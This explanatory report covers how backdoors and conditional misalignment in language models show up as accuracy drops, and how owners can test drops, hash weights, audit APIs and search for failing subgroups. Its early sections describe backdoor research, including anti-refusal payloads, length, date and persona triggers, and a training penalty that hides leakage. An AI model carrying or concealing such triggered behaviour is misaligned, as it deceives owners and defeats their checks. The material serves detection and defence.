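To measure leakage, an investigator has to know how often a clean model would produce the payload without the trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor into a model that sorts news articles into four topics, with one of the topics as the payload. The backdoored model assigned that topic to 24.2% of untriggered articles, but this was the topic's natural share, so it was not evidence of leakage. The same rate would suggest leakage if the payload were malicious code, which a clean model would rarely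 produce.

Several things besides the payload can change in a backdoored model. In 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some had an anti-refusal payload, which made them comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and others had a payload that changed the sentiment of their answers. The researchers compared each backdoored model with one fine-tuned on clean data, which separates the effect of the poisoned data from the effect of fine-tuning.

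Accuracy on three benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science) barely changed in most cases. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the changes ranged from roughly −7.5 to +10 points. The full test has 817 questions, so chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points between two models, but is unlikely to produce a gap of ten. The backdoored models were also significantly more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

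Yet when Hughes and colleagues gave the models harmful requests without the single-token trigger, most showed no leakage of the anti-refusal payload. The poison had changed how the models behaved on ordinary inputs, but not toward the payload. An owner who saw the TruthfulQA score change could fairly conclude that something had happened to the model. But a ten-point improvement would probably not raise suspicion, and a 7.5-point drop could equally come from many harmless causes.

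Hughes and colleagues consider many of these backdoors too crude for real use, because a developer who ran normal checks would reject the damaged model. Their results therefore give an owner limited information about the attacks that matter most. A backdoor in a model that has passed its checks is likely to be one that damages the model less.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found far more leakage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a trigger in every system prompt. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, with the trigger and under five other conditions, including no system prompt, and counted the misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones.

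A second version of the training added a penalty to the loss. When there is no system prompt, the penalty grows as the new model's answers differ more from the original model's. This is the normal-behaviour term from the training objective, with the original model's answers used in place of the correct ones.

| Trigger | Ordinary fine-tuning, trigger present | Trigger absent | With the penalty, trigger present | Trigger absent |
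|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

Without the penalty, an owner who asked a few ordinary questions would see that the model was faulty, and would probably conclude that the fault was always present. The trigger made a real difference, but it was easy to miss. For the random code, the owner would need about 150 independent answers with the trigger and 150 without it for the gap of 11.4 points to reach twice its standard error, and would also have to know the code. With the penalty, the backdoor was just as strong and nearly all the leakage was gone.

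The persona leaked less than the other triggers, which fits the main finding of the same work. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models to adopt habits, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with a user's mistakes, under different system prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed tied to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A persona presumably changes a model's state more than an arbitrary number does.

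The same poisoned data could also leak more in one model than in another because of what the owner had trained the model on before. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, with no system prompt, and then trained it to agree with users under particular prompts. Its rate of agreement differed by 7.4 points between the training prompt and other prompts, compared with 20.7 points in a model without the goblin training.

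### A contextual remainder that nobody planted

Trying to repair a fault that affects all inputs can also turn it into a conditional one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models with emergent misalignment. These models learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly on unrelated subjects, where they may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

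One common remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight general questions 100 times each. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when a system prompt told the models to put their answers in a code template, the shares were 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

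In another experiment, the trigger was a topic. The training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's.

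Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment was close to zero on the general questions and 0.41% with the code template. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question includes a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most runs. But adding the inoculation prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even a prompt telling the model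 never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in some runs.

Training on the model's own outputs, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced these effects without removing them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces both a general shift in behaviour and habits tied to features of the training data. The remedies mostly undo the general shift. This would also explain an earlier result they discuss, in which GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to plain questions and 65% when the wording suggested a coding task.

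Nobody planted most of these conditions, but the bad behaviour that remains under them can still work just like a backdoor. If a developer notices bad behaviour, retrains the model and gets clean results on the same tests, the retraining might have accidentally hidden the fault from those tests rather than removed it.

### Why the results differ

The clearest reason for the difference in leakage is the presence and type of trigger-free examples in the training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues, every example had the trigger, so a model that always misbehaved would fit the data perfectly. This corresponds to 100 poisoned examples out of 100 in the simplified calculation. Dubiński and colleagues mixed normal examples with the bad ones, so a model could lower its loss by telling them apart, and code formatting and fish were good cues for this. Souly and colleagues went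 further and trained on the same sort of harmful request with and without the trigger, so the trigger was almost the only difference between requests the model should refuse and those it should comply with.

Hughes and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples, which implies that they also trained their models on normal ones. That would explain why the payload rarely appeared without the trigger. It would also be compatible with the swings in TruthfulQA scores, if the normal examples didn't include questions like those in TruthfulQA.

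The experiments also measured different things. Hughes and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests, which the original models had already learned to refuse, while Zhao and colleagues looked for bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. The base models, payloads and trigger placement differed too, so comparing the papers can't show how much each factor contributed. The best evidence for the role of normal examples comes from within Zhao and colleagues' work, where the data, triggers and base model stayed the same and the penalty alone cut leakage from 28–49% to less than 5%.

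An attacker who understands this can reduce leakage, and an owner can't count on seeing any. A high rate of bad behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a trigger either. Whoever trained the model may simply not have included normal examples, or may not have intended a condition at all.

### Triggers that are not words

A trigger can be a whole topic, as the fish recipes show. Zhao and colleagues used a date, and He and colleagues used an instruction about the form of the answer. The latter group found that a limit on the number of sentences or a request for French worked as well as a limit on length. An owner who looks only for strange words may miss such triggers.

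The trigger in the attack by Wen and colleagues is the length of the input. A language model needs to know the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this also lets it detect how long the text is. In one news-sorting test, a backdoored version of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, had a clean accuracy of 91.01%, compared with 91.68% for a clean version. Its attack success rate was 96.88%, and other models reached 100%. On MMLU, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about 5.6 points, so the same kind of attack can barely affect clean accuracy on one task and noticeably reduce it on another.

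When Wen and colleagues tied the payload to one exact input length, inputs one token longer or shorter sometimes triggered it too. Adding more normal examples close to that length reduced these accidental activations but made the backdoor somewhat less reliable at the intended length. An owner might see the accidental activations as occasional, unexplained errors, because the inputs that fail share no word or topic.

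A backdoor can also require a later change to the model before its trigger works. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory attack on image models. The backdoor activates only if the image contains a trigger and the victim has customised the model through prompt learning, which adapts it to a new task. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before customisation, the same rate as in a clean model, and on about 99% afterwards.

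The attacker has to guess what the victim will use the model for. In one case where the guess was badly wrong, the backdoor still worked, but the fine-tuned model was nearly useless at its real task. The victim would have noticed general degradation and had no obvious reason to look for a trigger. A company that tests a downloaded model before fine-tuning should therefore test it again afterwards.

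Some conditions are so common in actual use that a backdoor looks like always-on degradation. Wen and colleagues point out that an ordinary conversation can grow past a length threshold without anyone adding a trigger. Suppose the company deploys its model as an assistant with long standing instructions and a record of the conversation so far, and 98% of requests exceed the threshold. If the model gets 90% of answers right below the threshold and 60% above it, users will experience an accuracy of

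0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%

The model would still score 90% on a benchmark of short questions, so the company might blame the serving software or decide that the benchmark was too easy. If the company's own test questions were also long, nearly all of them would meet the trigger condition, and the model would look generally bad in the test, as it did to users.

A date trigger can produce the same effect suddenly. If the system prompt includes the current date and the backdoor responds to every date after a certain day, the model will seem to get worse overnight with no change to its weights. Every request in normal use will then trigger the backdoor, and the old behaviour will return only if someone runs the model with an earlier date.

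## Checking that the drop is real and comes from the model

The company has two scores, 90% for the reference model and 80% for the suspect. It may have measured them months apart, on different machines or with different versions of the test, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Before looking for a trigger, it should run both models again on the same questions, with the same prompts, settings and serving software, and compare the answers question by question.

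### Comparing the answers question by question

Suppose the new run gives the same two scores. The 1,000 questions might then divide as follows:

| | Suspect right | Suspect wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 770 | 130 |
| Reference wrong | 30 | 70 |

The models did equally well on 840 questions, so the evidence about which is better lies in the other 160. If they were equally accurate, each of those questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and about 80 would go each way. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar turned this idea into a test. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference got right and c the number that only the suspect got right. McNemar's statistic is

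(b − c)² / (b + c) = (130 − 30)² / 160 = 62.5

For two equally accurate models, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. The chance of it reaching 62.5 is less than one in 100 trillion.

With only 100 questions, the same ten-point drop might come from counts of 13 and 3. The formula is an approximation that works less well with so few disagreements, but the exact calculation is easy. It is the chance that 16 tosses of a fair coin split 13 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction:

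2 × (560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.02

That is still evidence of a real drop, but a company that made 50 such comparisons between equally good models would expect about one result this extreme.

The test checks for a difference but doesn't measure its size. The standard error of the drop is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, where N is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% confidence interval for the true drop is about 7.6 to 12.4 points. With 100 questions, the interval is 2.4 to 17.6 points.

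Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of the exact test, since the owner wants to know only whether the model got worse. They also explain that comparing two overall scores with the usual error bars overstates the uncertainty. Those error bars treat the scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If both models score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions, the uncertainty is overstated by a factor of about 2.2. In one example, a version of Llama-3.1 8B that did part of its calculation at lower precision scored 0.79 points below the original, and the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

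Detecting a drop that small takes a lot of questions. From Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ at the 5% level requires roughly

N = 6.2 × (share of questions on which the models disagree) / δ²

Detecting a two-point drop takes about 1,550 questions if the two models disagree on 10% of them. Many tests are too small, and *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between quantised and full-precision models routinely have too little statistical power.

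*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) shows what a small test can and can't detect. It compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. The 8-bit version completed 30 tasks and the 3-bit version 31, but their results differed on 15 tasks. A test of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The 2-bit version was clearly worse. It completed only ten tasks, failing 21 that the 8-bit version completed and completing one that the 8-bit version failed. The researchers also repeated the analysis without ten pairs of twin tasks, which is a sensible check because McNemar's test assumes that tasks are independent, and near-duplicates count the same evidence twice.

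### Changes in the score that don't come from the weights

McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but it can't distinguish a change in the weights from any other consistent difference between the two runs. Such differences can be large.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models through six inference engines (the part of the serving software that runs the model). They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% with their reference engine and 74.3% with another engine, Ollama. This difference almost matches the company's ten-point drop, though the model was unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 61.9% and 78.5%, depending on the engine. But Qwen3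 30B's scores on the same test differed by at most 0.1 points, so an owner can't apply a standard correction to every model.

Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to rounding. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and changing the chip or batch size can change the order. As with quantisation, this matters most when two tokens have nearly equal probability. One different token can then change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a similar DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the batch size, even at temperature zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within a single engine, switching the code that computes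 attention, one part of the model's calculation, changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts, though the changed text wasn't necessarily wrong.

Tests in which a model works as an agent, running programs and using tools, have further sources of noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on computing resources than with the strictest limits, partly because infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The extra resources also let the model use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, so the two set-ups were not quite the same test. On SWE-bench, another programming benchmark, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below three points unless the set-ups match.

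Even an identical set-up gives different scores from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

The company can remove much of this noise before it applies McNemar's test. It can set the temperature to zero, or sample each question several times if it wants to test the model as users experience it. It can run both models on the same chips with the same batch size, and alternate between the models so that a busy period on the servers affects both equally. If another model grades the answers, the company should save the answers from both runs and grade them all with one version of the grader. Otherwise an update to the grader could look like a decline in the model.

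The set of questions can also change without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in two of its evaluations. A model that solves 90% of the 477 would score 90% in a run that leaves out the other 23 and 85.9% in a run that counts them as failures. Faulty questions are also common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A task that nobody can pass lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect b or c, but a task that accepts only one style of correct answer can favour one model.

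The company should also run the reference model twice and compare the answers. Kübler and colleagues note that answers often flip between right and wrong even when nobody has modified the model. If the two runs disagree on 50 questions, the company should not treat all 160 disagreements between the reference and the suspect as effects of the tampering or fine-tuning.

To find out whether the weights or the serving software caused the drop, the company can run both models on the production servers and on a clean test machine. If the reference also falls to 80% on the production servers, the serving software is probably at fault, as with the bugs Anthropic described in 2025. If the suspect scores 80% and the reference 90% on both systems, the cause is probably in the suspect's weights or the files supplied with them.

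The result is harder to interpret when the suspect does badly on only one system and the reference does well on both. Pape and colleagues found that some models are more sensitive than others to the choice of engine. But they also cite security research in which attackers used numerical differences between platforms to activate a backdoor. This pattern is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof of an attack.

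### The dispute over GPT-4

A dispute in 2023 showed that even a test with the same questions for both models can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and some took the results as confirmation.

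Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it when given a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds without removing what it learned in pre-training.

The 500 numbers were all prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on primes, zero on composites and 50% on an equal mixture. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore a change in the model's default answer. The programming score fell because the June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct code from running.

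Chen and colleagues later revised their paper. When they included composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell less than it had seemed to, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its programming score had also seemed to fall, but it rose from 52% to 70% once they removed the extra text around the code.

The revised figures don't entirely agree with the reply, because a model that guessed "prime" every time could not score 84% on an evenly mixed set. The March version may have done better on composites with a factor below 30, which are easier and which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out.

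The revision also shows that a change in behaviour can matter even without a loss of capability. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter, which is trivial to a person but serious for software that expects an exact answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can harm users as much as a real loss of ability. Zou himself says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to judge in general whether the models are getting better or worse.

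Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey to measure how much its answers varied by chance. The two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers, and the two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, which is more than randomness alone could explain.

The company should check that the right answers in its own test are balanced between "yes" and "no", or between A, B, C and D, and regrade the stored answers with a more forgiving grader. If the ten-point drop disappears, fine-tuning has probably changed the form of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. This doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a payload can also be a change in behaviour.

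### Checking the weight files

An owner who has the model's files can check whether the weights changed without querying the model, by comparing hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If the suspect's weight files have the same hashes as the reference's, the weights are identical and the drop must come from something else.

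The company's fine-tuned model differs from the reference by design, so the company needs other comparisons. It can compare the files on the production server with the hashes it recorded at the end of fine-tuning. If it trained an adapter, it can also compare the base weights with the supplier's published hashes. The tokeniser, prompt template and configuration files need the same check.

A mismatch can have many innocent causes, such as saving the weights in another format, rounding them or editing a note in the file. If only the format differs, the owner can load both files and compare the numbers directly. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was recorded, but any damage from poisoned training data would already have been in the weights by then. The recorded hash must also be kept where an attacker can't reach it, since anyone who can replace the weights may also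 be able to replace hashes stored beside them.

### Testing a model through its interface

Customers who reach a model only through another company's API can't hash its files, but they can compare its output with that of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two samples of text come from the same probability distribution. The test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the answers are right.

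The tester first chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens. The tester then collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1, so that the answers vary.

Next, the tester measures the similarity of every two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test statistic combines the average similarities:

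D = (reference with reference) + (suspect with suspect) − 2 × (reference with suspect)

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at six positions, two suspect answers also match at six, and a reference answer matches a suspect answer at five. Then D = 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If the two models had the same distribution, D would be close to zero.

To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester draws two samples from the reference, calculates D between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the observed D is larger than 95% of these values, the tester concludes that there is a difference. When more reference samples would cost too much, the tester can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two groups.

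In simulations, the test detected quantised models and watermarked models (whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern) with a median power of 77.4%, or about three times in four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test may therefore help an owner who suspects tampering but doesn't know which subject it affected.

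Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. On a programming test, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap, so a failure doesn't mean that the model was worse. An owner who finds a difference still needs the paired accuracy test.

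Passing the test also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It finds several that differ from the official versions, but warns that a pass doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that report the probabilities of their most likely tokens. The tester repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token each time and compares the average log probabilities at two times. The method's AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, was 0.915 on 290 altered models, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for a short algebra test. Guessing gives 0.5. Hourly checks would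 cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, reported the probabilities.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A real adapter trained longer or more aggressively should be easier to detect.

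Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed what had happened, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes without the reported probabilities. It looks for prompts where two or more tokens tie for most probable. At low temperature, even a slight change in the model can change which one appears, so one token of output can reveal it. The method in *DiFR* (2025) requires the provider's cooperation. The provider and the tester use the same random seed, so an honest server should pick almost the same tokens as a trusted copy of the model. This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output.

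More sensitive tests flag harmless changes more often. An honest provider may use a different temperature, discourage repetition or add its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such differences by setting the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With that threshold and 200 requests, an adapted version of model equality testing had no power to detect a service that sent 10% of requests to another model.

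Their own method needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. It calculates how improbable each answer is under that model, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. It falsely flagged each of 26 honest endpoints no more than 6.9% of the time. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. Its detection rate also fell in most experiments when only 5% of requests went to the substitute, so a fault that affects one request in a hundred would probably be even harder to find this way.

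## Looking at which inputs fail

Once the company has confirmed that its model's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, it can look at which questions the model newly gets wrong. The model may have become slightly less reliable on every question, or it may now fail a small group of questions every time and answer the rest as well as before. A backdoor trigger that happened to be in the test would produce the second pattern, but so would many harmless faults.

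### Two patterns behind one average

Suppose the reference model gets each of the 1,000 questions right 90% of the time. If the suspect gets each one right 80% of the time, its average is 80%. If it always fails 11.1% of the questions and still gets the others right 90% of the time, its average is the same:

0.889 × 0.9 + 0.111 × 0 = 0.80

One answer per question isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the model may always fail a question it got wrong or may have missed it by chance. The company should sample 20 answers per question from each model, 40,000 in all, at a temperature above zero so the answers can vary. A typical question goes from 18 right answers to 16 in the uniform case, while about 111 questions go from 18 to zero in the concentrated case.

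Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models had the same success rate on a question. Counts at least as uneven as 18 and 16 would occur about two times in three, so uniform damage is detectable only in the total across questions. Counts of 18 and zero would occur about once in 300 million times.

Real changes are usually messier. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, notes that a small change in the average can also result from many gains and losses that mostly cancel out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found this in every comparison between three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if Fisher's test was significant after correction for multiple testing and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. The table shows the change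 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because shuffling the labels of the two models produced no reliable changes. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across all their comparisons, but could detect none of them when they kept only one answer per question. They chose benchmarks on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, so the shares would probably be smaller on an easier test. But these were ordinary product updates, and each one made the model much worse on some questions.

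### Allowing for difficulty

Most of the questions that the suspect fails are hard questions. *FailureScope* (2026), a study of weaknesses in 18 language models, classes 836 of its 2,664 tasks as universal failures. A cluster of such tasks in the suspect's results isn't evidence for or against tampering. The company therefore needs to subtract the suspect's success rate on each question from the reference's. Subtracting item by item removes much of the difficulty that the two systems share, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains.

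Even after the subtraction, general degradation doesn't cost the same number of points on every question. The Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, describes this. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's overall ability and β is the easiness of the question. Suppose the damage lowers θ by 1. A question that the reference gets right 99% of the time falls to 97%, one at 90% falls to 77%, and one at 50% falls to 27%. The same general fault costs two points on an easy question and 23 on a middling one.

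General degradation should therefore produce a cluster of failures among questions of middling difficulty. The company can estimate the drop in θ from all the questions, use it to predict the suspect's success rate on each one, and look for questions where the actual rate is far lower, such as one that fell from 99% to zero.

Luck in the reference model's answers can also create false patterns. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and excluded the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong. Of the 187 questions on which the older model had scored at least 80%, 105 became reliably worse and none became better. Of the 454 on which it had scored at most 20%, 163 became better and none became worse. This is partly regression to the mean, since a very high score probably reflects some good luck that won't repeat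 in the next sample.

The counts are probably too high. Cacioli applied the same margin of error to every question, counting any change above about 17 points. For a question with a true success rate of 50%, two sets of ten answers from the same model would typically differ by about 22 points. The real data showed 270 apparent declines. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, 5% of the shuffles produced more than 229.

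The company can avoid the regression effect by sampling the reference twice. It can use the first set of answers to choose questions that the reference answers reliably, then compare the suspect's answers to those questions with the second set.

### Clusters that nobody planted

Luo and colleagues studied the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two fine-tuned versions of the open model Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers in total. One task has 250 questions about which edit of a name is most humorous. On these, one version did about 30 points better when the right option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

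To look for such patterns across all the models, Luo and colleagues extended the Rasch model by giving every model and every question a position on a map. For a given ability and easiness, the farther a model is from a question, the less likely it is to answer correctly. The 250 questions in a navigation task formed two separate groups on the map, one with the 145 questions whose right answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose right answer was "Yes". This grouping was stronger when the researchers scored the models on option letters than on the full text of the options, so part of it came from the scoring method.

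Language is another common cause. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average, 48% of questions in a multilingual mathematics test became significantly easier or harder, compared with the test's other questions, when asked in a language other than English. On a general-knowledge test, the figure was 32%.

The letter beside the right option and the language of the question should not affect whether a model knows the answer. Both therefore meet the definition of a condition, like the mention of Tibet in CrowdStrike's tests, but either can affect a model's answers without an attacker. Whole subjects can also get worse for ordinary reasons. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law but better at the other three.

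If 111 of the company's questions now always fail, an ordinary weak spot is more likely than a backdoor, because an attacker would avoid such a common trigger.

### Searching for failing subgroups

An owner who doesn't know what the failing inputs have in common can search for a shared feature. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a subset of the data that shares some feature. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs that is coherent enough for a person to interpret and whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin.

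The easiest search uses labels that the owner already has, such as the subject, language, length and source of each question. It compares the models' success rates for each label and for combinations of labels. Other methods turn each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for clusters of similar inputs with many errors. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, these methods don't require the owner to guess which inputs might fail.

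In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) search for differences between two models, so their method is suited to comparing a suspect with a reference. For each word in a large collection of text, they record 768 numbers that represent the word in its context, and the probability each model gave it. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few features out of 3,000. They weight the two probabilities heavily in training so that the features reflect differences in performance as well as meaning.

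For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature only if the models' probabilities for those words have a median gap above 0.1 or a median ratio above about 2.7. Another language model then describes the group of words, and the researchers correct or reject the description if it doesn't fit. They tried this on about 80 million words and found differences as narrow as exclamation marks after emotional statements. A search this detailed might find a trigger word, but only if the word is in the text.

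The description a search gives to a group of inputs can be misleading. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on an automatically found group often doesn't do badly on the full set of inputs that fit the group's description. For example, a search might label 12 failed questions "chemistry" even though the suspect model answers the other 60 chemistry questions as well as the reference model does.

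Results from small groups of inputs need particular caution. In Xu and Wu's data, accuracy on military science fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the test contained only four questions on the subject. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes a tool for finding such groups, notes that small ones are more likely to be artefacts of overfitting. In one of its examples, a classifier's 80% accuracy on a group of 8,538 people was stronger evidence of a problem than its 69% accuracy on a group of 122.

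### Correcting for the number of groups

Anyone who checks enough groups of questions will find one with a high failure rate, even if the model's errors are completely random. Suppose the suspect model has a 20% chance of failing each question, and the company checks 200 groups of 20 questions each. By chance, about two of the groups will have at least nine failures, a failure rate of 45% or more.

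The Bonferroni correction for testing many groups divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 groups, a result counts only if its p-value is at most 0.00025. The stricter threshold makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

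p-value at rank i ≤ i × 0.05 / m

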